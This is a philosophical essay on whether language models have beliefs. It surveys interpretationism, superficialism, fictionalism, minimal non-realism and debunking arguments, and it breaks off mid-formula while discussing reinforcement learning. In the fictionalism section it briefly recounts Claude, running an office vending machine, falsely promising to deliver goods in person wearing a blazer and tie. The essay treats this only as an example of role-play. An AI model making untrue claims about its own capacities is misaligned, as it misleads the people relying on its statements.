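In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett asked how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. He described three strategies, which he called stances.

From the physical stance, the player works out the computer's move from its physical state and the laws of physics, which is possible in principle but would take far too long. From the design stance, the player assumes that the computer works as its programmers intended and predicts the move from the program. This is much quicker, but it fails if the computer is broken. From the intentional stance, the player assumes that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will do whatever is rational given those beliefs and desires. If only one move saves the computer's queen, the player can predict that move without knowing anything about the program.

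Dennett held that a believer is any system whose behaviour one can reliably predict from the intentional stance. He denied that this makes beliefs mere fictions. In *True Believers* (1981) he imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors by telephone, they can predict every movement of his fingers. But the broker could have placed the same order with quite different movements, and the market would have reacted in the same way. Dennett thought that Martians who didn't notice this would have missed something real.

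The user's remark about the chatbot likewise groups different computations together. The network does different arithmetic when someone asks in French for the capital, but a person who attributes the belief expects "Paris" either way.

### When a pattern is real

A critic could object that such patterns exist only in the interpreter's mind. Dennett replied in *Real Patterns* (1991) with a test from the mathematics of data compression. A pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete copy, whether or not anyone has found that description. Data with no shorter description are random.

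Dennett's illustration was a set of pictures of black and white bars, in which noise had spoiled some pictures more than others. Suppose a picture has 900 dots. Listing every dot as black or white takes 900 bits. If the bars are perfect, a short instruction such as "ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on" replaces the whole list. If noise has reversed a proportion p of the dots at random, the instruction needs a list of corrections, which takes on average about 900 × H(p) bits, where

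H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If one dot in a hundred is reversed, the corrections take about 73 bits. If a quarter are reversed, they take about 730, which is still fewer than the 900 needed to list every dot. If half are reversed, the corrections take all 900 bits and the bars have disappeared. So a pattern can be real even if many of the data don't fit it. This matters for belief because people forget things and act out of character, and chatbots sometimes give silly answers.

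An interpreter can also leave out the corrections and accept some mistakes. Dennett's example was John Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. One arrangement of five cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. A person who thinks in terms of gliders can predict far ahead without checking each cell, but will go wrong if a glider runs into something they hadn't noticed. It seems perverse to deny that there are gliders, even though no cell moves and the grid contains nothing but cells.

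### What Haugeland thought was missing

Haugeland replied in *Pattern and Being* (1993) that Dennett was using "pattern" to mean both an orderly arrangement of elements, such as dots, and something that people recognise, such as a face or a tune. The compression test suits arrangements of dots because the data are already divided into elements, but behaviour is not. Before anyone can say that a chatbot's answers form a pattern, they have to recognise "Paris" and "It's Paris, of course" as the same answer. People can recognise things wrongly, so Haugeland wanted to know what makes an interpreter right, beyond the pattern seeming to be there.

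Haugeland used chess as a model. People can play it with wooden pieces, bottle tops or symbols on a screen, so a bishop is whatever plays a bishop's part under the rules, regardless of its shape or material. Players can also use the rules to detect mistakes. If a player takes a piece to be a bishop and it moves straight up the board, either somebody has made an illegal move, the player has misidentified the piece, or the game isn't chess. Haugeland called such rules constitutive standards. He thought that adopting a stance requires committing to its standards, not just finding a description useful.

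The intentional stance judges a belief attribution by whether the system acts rationally given that belief. Suppose a user says that a chatbot believes Paris is the capital of France, and the chatbot then sends a tourist to Lyon to see the French parliament. The user must either explain the mistake, perhaps by saying that the chatbot is playing a role, or withdraw the attribution. If the user instead credited the chatbot with a new and stranger belief after every surprise, the attributions could never be wrong, and so they wouldn't describe anything.

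Haugeland's requirement makes beliefs harder to attribute than the compression test alone does. It is also less precise than the rules of chess, which never allow a bishop to move straight up the board. People are irrational every day and we still call them believers, so interpreters have to judge how much irrationality is compatible with having beliefs.

### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use interpretationism to argue against bibliotechnism, their name for the view that a language model is a "cultural technology" like a library or a printing press. The psychologist Alison Gopnik is its best-known defender. On this view, a model has no beliefs, desires or intentions and only passes on what people have written, so any meaning in its output must come from people.

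Lederman and Mahowald begin by making bibliotechnism as strong as they can. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to the poet because a chain of causes leads back to the biographer who wrote it, even if the page blew into a faulty copier by accident. New sentences are harder to explain, since nobody wrote them. But a simple program could take "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swap in another name from its data, producing "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it means something because its words and structure came from human writing. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models do something similar on a larger scale. The models write intelligible text because they learned from intelligible text, and would presumably write gibberish if they had learned from gibberish.

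This explanation doesn't cover names that a model makes up. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet in favour of the third estate (the commoners of pre-revolutionary France), was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Presumably nobody in the training data had called him that, so the name can't have inherited its reference from an earlier use.

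A bibliotechnist could look for the missing human intention in other people. The people who rated the model's replies during training might have had it, but a model without that training could probably do the task as well. The developers might have had it, just as the maker of a thermometer intends it to report temperatures that nobody has yet thought of. But if another team had built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, its text would seem no less meaningful. The user who wrote the prompt may have intended the name to refer to whoever fits the clues, yet it would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random program had written the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald find the appeal to the reader most promising, but they object that a reader could equally understand words that the wind had formed in sand, and those words mean nothing. These replies rest on intuitions about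 odd cases, which a bibliotechnist may not share.

They think it is simpler to say that GPT-4 intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. That hypothesis also predicts what GPT-4 would say next. If someone asked where Starlight was born, it should answer Arras.

A single conversation is weak evidence for such an intention. The clue about the pamphlet fits the Abbé Sieyès better than Robespierre, since Sieyès wrote *What Is the Third Estate?*, and Sieyès survived the Terror. GPT-4 may have combined facts about the French Revolution without settling on anyone. In 2023, Shanahan and two colleagues described a similar possibility in twenty questions, where a chatbot that claims to have thought of an object may name a different one each time someone regenerates its final answer. An interpretationist could test this by stopping GPT-4 after each clue and asking many times who Starlight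 is. If it nearly always said Robespierre, the intention would explain something. Lederman and Mahowald report no such test, and say that much more work is needed to establish how reliable the behaviour is. They also propose a harder task, in which a model draws a new picture from keyboard characters, names its parts and uses the names to describe it, but they assume that models would succeed.

They don't claim to have shown that interpretationism is true. Their conclusion is that anyone who gives it some chance of being true should become more confident that language models have beliefs. Suppose someone gives interpretationism a 30 per cent chance, and thinks models have a 50 per cent chance of having beliefs if it is true and 10 per cent if it is false. Overall that makes

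0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22

If cases like Marion Starlight raise the 50 per cent to 80 per cent and change nothing else, the total becomes 0.31. That is a real increase, but the total would hardly change for someone who was almost sure that interpretationism is false.

### Starting from what anyone can see

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, want a stronger conclusion and think they can reach it without a theory of belief. Biologists found frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog. To learn whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we ask a Mandarin speaker to talk to her. In the same way, they say, anyone who asks Claude for the capital of Spain can see that it answers the question. They assume by default that things that answer questions normally understand them, know the answers and have aims, though good contrary evidence can overturn this.

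Against sceptics, they argue that people are extremely good at telling which things have minds. Hardly anyone, for example, thinks a refrigerator has one. If pressed, they would put our reliability well above 99 per cent. ELIZA is an awkward case for them, but they reply that it didn't fool people for long. In one transcript, a vice-president mistook it for a person but called the exchange ridiculous after four sentences from ELIZA.

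The record is impressive, but it comes mostly from telling people and animals apart from things that can't hold a conversation. A cashier who never confuses banknotes with leaflets hasn't shown that she can spot a good forgery. Chatbots learned from human writing, so they might show all the usual signs of a mind whether or not they had one. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that our judgement could fail here but say nobody has given them a reason to take the possibility seriously. A sceptic will think training on human writing is such a reason.

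Unlike interpretationists, Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour as evidence of belief, not as what belief consists in. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is probably the murderer, even though an innocent person could end up in the same position. They can therefore admit that Block's lookup table would have no beliefs and still trust the ordinary signs of belief in a chatbot.

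### Belief with an asterisk

Eric Schwitzgebel thinks beliefs are like personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act, feel and think as extraverts do, whatever in the brain produces these dispositions. *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* applies this to the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. To believe this is just to be disposed to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. Schwitzgebel calls the view superficialism because, on this view, what someone believes depends only on facts near the surface, not on how their brain or program is organised underneath.

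Schwitzgebel defends this view by asking why we care what people believe. In his example, Trina believes the dungarees are hideous, while Jordan, who has the same dispositions but a very different internal architecture, only "schmelieves" it. We would want a word for what the two friends share. That word would be more useful than "believes" or "schmelieves" in these narrow senses, and we would use it for new acquaintances, whose internal architecture we know nothing about. He thinks "believe" already is this word, or should be.

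His surface includes conscious experience, such as the feeling of revulsion, so he thinks that a system with no experiences could be a borderline believer at best. He expects people to disagree about consciousness in AI for a long time. For use in the meantime he offers the term "belief\*", which requires the right behaviour but no experience. It does much the same job as Chalmers's "quasi-belief", but comes with a list of conditions. Applied to the usual example, a language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if:

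- it consistently says so when someone asks directly;
- it frequently says so when the fact is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies this, claims not to know it, or denies something that obviously follows from it;
- it commonly draws obvious conclusions from this and its other beliefs\* when they matter to what it is about to write;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it meets evidence against the claim.

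Models from early 2025 did well on Paris, but Schwitzgebel found that they failed on many other subjects. ChatGPT 4.5 kept changing its answer about whether waffles are better than eggs. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, its answer began with iron, gave iron two different atomic numbers, and ended with the correct element, cobalt. Newer models may have more beliefs\* than these. He sets no exact threshold for attributing a belief\*, and says an attribution only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand.

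He also imagines a robot that fetches a patient's pills. Someone moves the pills while it is away, and it returns to the old drawer. Nurses will say that it thinks the pills are still there, and they won't bother to add an asterisk to "thinks". Schwitzgebel predicts that the word "belief" will eventually change its meaning to cover such machines. If he is right, it will one day be true to say that robots believe things, but that wouldn't make it true in today's sense of the word.

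### Beliefs that come in degrees

Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, agrees that belief places few requirements on how a system works internally, but he doesn't think this holds for every mental state. Some people have no mental imagery and yet can judge accurately whether one shape is a rotated version of another. We say that they manage without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it, because our concept of imagery is partly about how a person does the task. Shevlin calls such concepts deep, and gives nausea as another example. Belief is shallow by comparison. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming, we say that she believes eating meat is wrong without first asking about her neurons.

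He therefore suggests treating language models as minimal cognitive agents, which may have beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. He admits that they fail some stricter tests. On one theory, believing something involves being made uncomfortable by contrary evidence, which is unlikely to be true of a chatbot. But a theory can be right about human belief and too narrow for belief in general. A biologist who studied only vertebrates might define vision partly by the kind of cell they use to detect light, and that definition would exclude insects, which use a different kind.

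Whether a language model has beliefs also needn't have a yes-or-no answer. Shevlin suggests that we compare states by how well they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with others in reasoning and how much feeling is attached to them. Human beliefs already vary widely, from political convictions to beliefs about where one left one's glasses. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but they don't develop a wider account of who did it or why. A chatbot's state about Paris would presumably combine freely with others and carry no feeling, and its state about something a user told it this morning may last only as long as the conversation.

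Degrees of belief in this sense let people describe a chatbot without pretending it is just like a person. They also make attributions harder to refute, since almost any state is slightly belief-like in some respect. Researchers would need ways of measuring these dimensions to make firm claims, and Shevlin doesn't provide any.

### Pretence and shorthand

Fictionalists also keep the talk of belief, but they claim less by treating it as a pretence. Readers of detective stories can say what Sherlock Holmes suspects, and guess what he will do next, without thinking that he exists. Shevlin develops such a view from the suggestion that chatbots play roles, made by Shanahan and colleagues, who did not themselves deny that models have mental states. Fictionalism works well for some of the odder things chatbots write. When Anthropic put a copy of Claude in charge of a vending machine in its office,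 the chatbot promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. We can treat that promise as part of a role without supposing that Claude believed it owned those clothes.

Shevlin raises a practical and a theoretical problem for fictionalism. The practical problem is that companies design companion apps such as Replika to make users forget they are pretending, so users have to keep suppressing a reaction that the apps are built to cause. The theoretical problem is that, if no believer writes or plays a chatbot's role, fictionalists have to explain why the pretence predicts its behaviour so well. By contrast, we can predict what a character in a play will do because the author and actors have real beliefs about how such a person behaves.

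One explanation is that real people wrote the training text. The model might assemble their words as players do in "exquisite corpse", a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story or drawing after seeing only a fragment of it. Shevlin thinks the comparison fits early models, which switched between voices, much better than current assistants, which keep a stable character, take in new information and act on it. A fictionalist can reply that later training produced the stable character, but will find it harder to explain how an assistant uses what a user has just said about where the keys are, because beliefs are supposed to keep track of such facts.

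Another proposal is that "it believes" is shorthand for facts about the machine, as "the kettle wants descaling" is shorthand for a fact about limescale. Shorthand has the advantage over pretence that it can be literally true, but it is hard to say what the longer version would be. The user's remark can't be shorthand for a statement about the chatbot's weights, because the user knows nothing about them and would say the same of a different model. It might be shorthand for a statement about what the chatbot would say and do in various circumstances. That statement would be an endless list, as Schwitzgebel points out in the dungarees case, and would amount to a description of a belief\*. The shorthand reading would then differ from Schwitzgebel's only over whether "believe" means something more when we apply it to people.

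Cappelen and Dever note that people have no widely used way of describing what chatbots do without words like "understand" and "answer". Someone who says at 11.55 that it is noon can give the exact time if pressed, but a user who says a chatbot believes something about Paris has no more exact description to give.

### Beliefs that exist without being real

The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko weakens belief attributions in another way. In his book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), he argues that beliefs exist but aren't real, a position he calls minimal non-realism. He replied to a group of critics in the journal *Studia Semiotyczne* in 2026.

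Zawidzki, in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, traces the distinction to David Lewis. On Lewis's view, it takes very little for a property to exist, because even an arbitrary collection of things corresponds to one. Some properties are more natural than others, and for Posłajko only the natural ones are real. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko points out that if we learn that an animal is a predator, we can expect it to have many other features, whereas if we learn that a thing is a valve, we learn very little else about it. He thinks that people who share a belief are more like valves. The belief that the sea is cold predicts little by itself except what a person will say about the sea, since she may stay on the beach or, if she likes cold water, run straight in.

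Posłajko also thinks that ordinary people are probably wrong to see beliefs as stored inner states that cause actions. Churchland shares this suspicion, but Posłajko doesn't want to eliminate belief attributions. He says they can still be true as long as we use beliefs to show how actions make sense and stop treating them as causes.

Zawidzki replies that belief attributions help us predict more than Posłajko allows. For example, a detective who tricks a suspect into giving himself away has to know what the suspect believes. Following Dennett, Zawidzki argues that such predictions work because natural selection tends to produce animals that act sensibly in light of their beliefs and desires, much as it produces wings that suit the laws of aerodynamics. Programmers make a chess computer act sensibly in the same way, and one could add that training does this for a language model. Posłajko answers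 that his critics are optimistic but offer no decisive evidence, and that people may predict one another using skills that don't depend on attributing beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder's experiment bears on this dispute, though neither philosopher mentions it. In the experiment, quasi-beliefs helped predict models' bets and decisions as well as the opinions they gave when asked. But the result concerns one model at a time, so it doesn't show what Posłajko wants to see, that all the people and machines that share a belief have something surprising in common.

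Schwitzgebel expected Posłajko to count robots as believers, since nothing stops us from extending a concept that has no hidden essence. Posłajko declined to do so. He describes a robot that is roughly a cross between a chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner. It answers questions and steers itself towards goals that someone else has set, but it has no plans or motives of its own. He thinks these dispositions may be too limited to make it a believer. He adds that we should ask whether calling robots believers would serve our social and moral aims. Even Dennett, who had long been willing to attribute beliefs to machines, described AI systems in 2023 as "counterfeit people", and Posłajko takes this to mean that Dennett had rejected the idea that language models are believers.

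### Thermostats and ELIZA

The main difficulty for views like these is that almost anything might count as a believer. A thermostat acts as if it wanted the room to be at 20 degrees and believed it was too cold. In a 1979 paper, McCarthy accepted that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate, though he thought it more useful to ascribe them to machines whose workings we don't understand.

Lederman and Mahowald avoid such results by comparing explanations. They say that belief explains behaviour well only if the explanation is sufficiently simpler than the alternatives and sufficiently accurate across a wide range of circumstances. Gravity explains an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground does, because it is just as simple and makes better predictions. But explaining why someone bought a coffee in terms of her cells would be vastly more complicated than citing her beliefs,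 and hardly more accurate.

The same comparison gives no reason to attribute beliefs to a thermostat, because "it switches the heating on below 20 degrees" is as short as any statement of its beliefs and leaves nothing out. It also answers Congdon's worry about ELIZA, which worked by simple rules. One of them turned "I am X" into "How long have you been X?" Someone who knows this rule can predict that if a user types "I am the capital of France", ELIZA will ask how long they have been the capital of France. Nobody would predict that from ELIZA's supposed desire to know more about the user. No one has a short, accurate list of rules for a modern chatbot.

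This reply means that interpretationists would have to withdraw their belief attributions to the chatbot if engineers ever found such a list for it, and to people if neuroscientists found one for the brain. The lookup table also remains a problem, because describing its conversations in terms of beliefs would be far shorter than listing its entries.

Dennett accepted that there is no sharp boundary between systems that have beliefs and systems that don't. In *True Believers*, he pointed out that a thermostat used to heat a room could instead control the water in a tank, so nothing about the device itself makes its states about room temperature. As it gains more sensors and more ways to act, fewer interpretations fit, but there is no particular point at which it begins to have real beliefs. Shevlin accepts that we can predict a chess computer by attributing beliefs to it, but these concern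 only chess. He suspects that whatever it has in common with people would be too general to be of much scientific interest. Language models have belief-like states about almost everything people write about and can combine them, so he thinks comparing them with people is more promising.

These replies exclude thermostats, or put them at the bottom of a scale, but they differ on chatbots. The chatbot that answers "Paris" from its weights alone could be a minimal cognitive agent on Shevlin's account, and it believes\* that Paris is the capital by Schwitzgebel's conditions. It would probably fail Posłajko's test, since it makes no plans of its own.

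### Whether anything inside could prove an attribution wrong

Dennett held, in effect, that nothing inside a person could directly settle which beliefs that person has. Two people can describe the same noisy picture as different patterns, each with its own list of exceptions, and save the same number of bits. He thought two interpreters could likewise attribute different beliefs to the same person, and even make different predictions, without there being any deeper fact about which beliefs the person really had.

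Findings about a chatbot's internals can still count indirectly, by showing what it would do. Suppose researchers discovered that a chatbot's weights would make it answer "Lyon" in any conversation that mentioned a certain date. Dennett could then withdraw or qualify the attribution even if nobody had yet mentioned the date. Schwitzgebel could do the same, and he would also count evidence that the chatbot has no conscious experience, since without experience it would have a belief\* but at best a borderline belief.

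Cappelen and Dever argue that mechanistic interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding mental states. To show that it isn't necessary, they compare reasoning with grammar. Suppose a speaker produces sentences from memorised phrases and shortcuts, while a separate part of her brain contains the rules of grammar and occasionally corrects the shortcuts. She follows the rules, but a scientist who examined her brain only while she was speaking would find nothing but shortcuts. The corrections could even come from other people. So failing to find steps of logical inference in a chatbot doesn't show that it isn't reasoning.

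Cappelen and Dever's argument that interpretability isn't sufficient is a version of the objection about who chose the label. If the image that activates an artificial neuron most strongly looks like a dog's snout, the researchers are still the ones calling it a snout. Cappelen and Dever imagine that a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lights up whenever someone thinks about Aristotle. The shape wouldn't show that the person was thinking about Argentina.

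The objection is weaker where researchers have tested a label by changing the state it describes, as they did with the Othello model. Something can also be good evidence without being necessary or sufficient, as smoke is for fire. Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour as this kind of evidence, so they have no reason to dismiss findings about a model's internals, and they allow that such findings might reveal something about content when combined with philosophical argument. Unlike an interpretationist who cares only about behaviour, Cappelen and Dever could withdraw the attribution if someone opened up a chatbot and found a lookup table.

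Shevlin leaves open whether people's beliefs and the corresponding states in language models belong to one scientific kind. If researchers found that the two had only behaviour in common, he thinks a unified account might have to fall back on a broad interpretationism.

Posłajko's view, by contrast, is at risk if interpretability research succeeds. He holds that beliefs aren't real because we have no good evidence of states that have propositional content, cause behaviour and support surprising generalisations, though he says the question is still open. If researchers found such states in a language model, he would have to accept that its beliefs were real, and he might have to say that a chatbot's beliefs are more real than its users'.

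## Does a mechanistic explanation make belief superfluous?

Someone with access to the chatbot's weights could recompute every step from the user's question to the word "Paris" without mentioning a belief. Critics of belief attributions conclude that belief adds nothing to the explanation. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) makes this argument about a model that has to complete the words "Mao Zedong was...". On this account, people who type this are only asking which words are likely to come next, though they may feel they are asking for an opinion, and the model needs no belief about Mao to supply those words.

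In its strongest form, the argument is that we have no reason to think the chatbot has beliefs, not that it has none. Once passengers at a railway station know that software plays a recorded apology after every delay of five minutes, they have no reason to think that anything in the loudspeaker is sorry. The user attributed a belief to the chatbot because it answered a question. If the arithmetic fully explains the answer, the answer may be no better evidence of belief than the recorded apology is of regret. This is a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a model's training or mechanism removes the reason its behaviour seemed to give for attributing a mental state.

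### Four debunking arguments

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, sort debunking arguments by what they appeal to and what they conclude. A debunker can appeal to how developers trained the model or to how the trained model works. The conclusion can be that a mental state is superfluous, because something else already explains the behaviour, or that it is excluded, because a system of this kind couldn't have it. Their examples, in shortened form, are:

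| | Superfluous | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Models describe experiences because they learned from text in which people describe theirs, so their reports are no sign of consciousness. | Understanding comes only from a history of communicating with other speakers, and models have no such history. |
| **Mechanism** | Next-token prediction fully explains a model's apparent assertions, so we needn't suppose that it has beliefs. | Matrix multiplication is a disembodied process, and only a system with a body can feel pain. |

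They set two requirements for showing that a mental state is superfluous. The debunking explanation must compete with the mental explanation, so that accepting one means rejecting the other. It must also be the better of the two.

### Neurons and geography lessons

A complete account of the geography teacher's brain wouldn't mention belief either, yet hardly anyone concludes that she has no beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore argue that the debunker must either accept that the same reasoning rules out human beliefs or explain why a description in terms of arithmetic rules out belief in a chatbot when one in terms of nerve signals doesn't rule it out in a person. Churchland would accept the first option. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes a similar point with a piano, which can produce harmony even though it is a collection of hammers striking strings.

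An account of how someone learned to give an answer needn't compete with the claim that they believe it, so it isn't enough for a debunker to point out that the teacher, unlike the model, was never trained to predict tokens. The teacher says "Paris" because her own teachers drilled her in capitals, which is also how she came to believe it. Grzankowski and colleagues add that predicting the next token in a broad body of text includes many more specific tasks. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and predicting what follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem. A model might fail to learn logic from such examples, but the training objective doesn't imply that it must fail.

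*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes two meanings of "next-token prediction", which can refer to how a model learned or to how it outputs text. Neither meaning specifies what the model's layers compute to produce each token.

A better reply for the debunker is that we have other evidence about the teacher. Each of us can reason from our own case, since she has the same kind of brain and grew up in a similar way. With the chatbot we have little besides its behaviour. This difference means that losing the behavioural evidence would matter more for the chatbot, but it doesn't show that behaviour stops being evidence of belief once we can explain it as arithmetic.

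### The causal exclusion argument

Philosophers have an older argument that neurons and beliefs do compete. Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Events don't routinely have two separate sufficient causes, like a man whom two assassins happen to shoot at the same instant.
3. Beliefs are something over and above physical states.
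4. So beliefs don't cause physical events.

If this is right, the chatbot's operations are enough to put "Paris" on the screen, and a belief distinct from them has nothing left to cause. Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is a good reason to think the two explanations compete. But they also point to how much would be lost by denying that beliefs and desires cause actions. They quote Fodor, who wrote that if his wanting something isn't literally responsible for his reaching for it, "it's the end of the world". Many philosophers would rather accept that actions have two sufficient causes than accept that loss.

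A reducer can reject the third premise. If the belief is a state inside the network, there is only one cause, which we can describe in two ways. Kim would then ask whether that state produces "Paris" because of what it is about or only because of its numbers. The philosopher Stephen Yablo answered this sort of question by imagining a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a scarlet tile, the tile's being scarlet is enough to make it peck, but "because it was red" is the better explanation, since the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson tile too. In the same way, one exact set of activations is enough to produce "Paris", but the chatbot would have given the same answer to a question in French, which produces different activations. If both sets of activations share something that carries the content about Paris, that shared feature is a better candidate for the cause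 than the exact numbers are.

The argument most threatens people who, like Haugeland, refuse to identify beliefs with physical states but still want beliefs to cause things. It doesn't threaten Posłajko's position, because he already denies that beliefs cause things.

The argument also helps a local eliminativist less than it seems to. It applies to the teacher as much as to the chatbot, and it concludes only that beliefs cause nothing, not that there are none. It even threatens the debunker's own explanation in terms of matrix multiplication, because the voltages in the computer's chips are enough to produce the word. The debunker can defend that explanation by reducing multiplication to electrical events, but a representationalist hopes to defend belief in the same way.

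### When training does take the evidence away

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the explanations plausibly compete when a model reports experiences. The training text is full of descriptions of pain, grief and sunsets, so a model that has learned to continue such text can write "I feel sad" whether or not it feels anything.

Probabilities show why this matters. If E is the claim that the system has experiences and R is its report of them, then

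P(E | R) = P(R | E)P(E) / [P(R | E)P(E) + P(R | not E)P(not E)]

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has experiences, and the system then reports having them. If the system had never encountered human talk about experience, they might put the probability of that report at 50 per cent with experiences and 1 per cent without them. The report should then raise their estimate to about 85 per cent. But if training on human text makes the report 95 per cent likely whether or not the system has experiences, their estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

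Both explanations could be true, since a conscious model could also have learned from people how to describe its feelings, so requiring the explanations to compete is a little too strict. A debunker can succeed just by showing that the behaviour would be about as likely without the mental state.

It is harder to show this for the belief about Paris. The word "Paris" alone is weak evidence, because a model that had memorised one sentence could produce it. But the user also expects the chatbot to answer in French, to reject Lyon and to send a tourist to the right city. On the less demanding theories of belief, whatever made all of this likely would come close to being the belief. Many people think a system could behave just as if it had experiences without having any, but fewer would say the same about belief, although a representationalist would count Blockhead as such a case.

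Sometimes an explanation from training is clearly better than one that attributes belief. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, report that when researchers asked GPT-4 how many letters were in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. The results for 29 are a good reason to withdraw the explanation that GPT-4 counted the letters and knew how many there were, even though someone who saw only the lists of 30 would accept it.

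### What the training objective predicts

Debunkers usually claim that their explanation is better because it is simpler. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that simplicity decides between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good, and that the mechanistic one explains very little. Their example is the Sally-Anne task, a psychological test for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. If a model gives the right answer because it can work out what other people believe, it should also handle quite different stories about mistaken people. The mechanistic explanation, that the model predicts the next token, would have been just as true if the model had given the wrong answer.

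Someone might object that the debunker does make a prediction, namely that the model will fail if the story changes slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this prediction comes from the further hypothesis that the model matches superficial patterns. Training on next-token prediction is consistent with that hypothesis but doesn't imply it.

They are right about matrix multiplication but too dismissive of training. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted from the training objective that models would do better when the right answer was probable text, even in tasks where probability shouldn't matter. Their experiments supported this prediction. According to Ku and colleagues, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13 per cent of the time when it was an improbable string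 of words. Nobody would have predicted that gap by asking what GPT-4 believed about ciphers.

This helps the debunker explain some mistakes, but it is hard to extend to everything a model gets right. The claim that a model always picks the most common word makes clear predictions, but they are often wrong. People write "Sydney" more often than "Canberra", yet a good chatbot gives Canberra as the capital of Australia. The debunker can answer that "Canberra" is more common after that question. That works for familiar questions, but if nobody has ever written a question down, there are no occurrences to count. The debunker can then say only that the model picks a word to which it assigns a high probability, which is what we wanted to explain.

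Ku and colleagues don't treat the training objective as competing with other explanations. Following the neuroscientist David Marr, they distinguish between the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. The objective helps us understand the problem, and beliefs, if the chatbot has any, would be among the representations.

### Genes, organisms and tokens

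Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give advice on baking. The first can list the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but is little help with whisking an egg. Both predict tokens, so token prediction alone can't explain the difference. A debunker could correctly add that the models learned from different texts, but this explains the difference only together with an account of what each model learned from them.

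Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare the claim that models only predict tokens with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which holds that natural selection ultimately works only on genes. George Williams put forward this view in the 1960s, and Richard Dawkins popularized it in the 1970s. Grzankowski and colleagues suspect that both claims appeal to people because it is tempting to think that once we know how something is put together piece by piece, nothing else needs explaining.

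The philosopher David Hull distinguished two roles in evolution. Replicators, such as genes, get copied. Interactors, such as whole animals, deal with the world, and their success or failure determines which replicators get copied. For example, a gene for sharp eyesight may spread because hawks that carry it catch more mice, and we can't explain its success without mentioning hawks. Some "selfish" stretches of DNA make extra copies of themselves while disrupting the genome they belong to. To understand them, biologists have to consider selection on both the stretch and the whole genome.

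The analogy compares tokens to genes, and sentences and paragraphs to organisms. The model builds a reply one token at a time, but the reply is good because the whole of it answers the question. Attention lets each prediction depend on many earlier tokens. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue that the model has thereby learned a network of associations among tokens, and that people overlook this network when they say the model only predicts the next token.

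The analogy has two limits. First, the three philosophers write that the gene's-eye view is now generally thought to be insufficient, but its defenders can accept most of what Hull said. Dawkins distinguished replicators from the "vehicles" that carry them and still thought that adaptations exist for the good of genes. A debunker could likewise agree that replies matter and still think that tokens are more fundamental. Second, sentences aren't beliefs, so if the analogy works, it shows that the chatbot really does answer questions but not that it believes its answers.

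### What reinforcement learning changes

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also argue that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, its makers added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its makers have largely left the formula alone, so the philosophers think its function is still only to displace water. They think language models are like Play-Doh, because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

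Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own replies and developers reward the good ones. In the earlier training on text, each token has its own right answer, the token that actually came next. So anyone who thinks that only tokens matter can point out that developers corrected the model token by token. But most reinforcement learning set-ups reward a whole sequence, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

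Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, describe a common method in which the model writes several replies to the same question and each reply gets a reward r. The method then computes how much better or worse each reply did than the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

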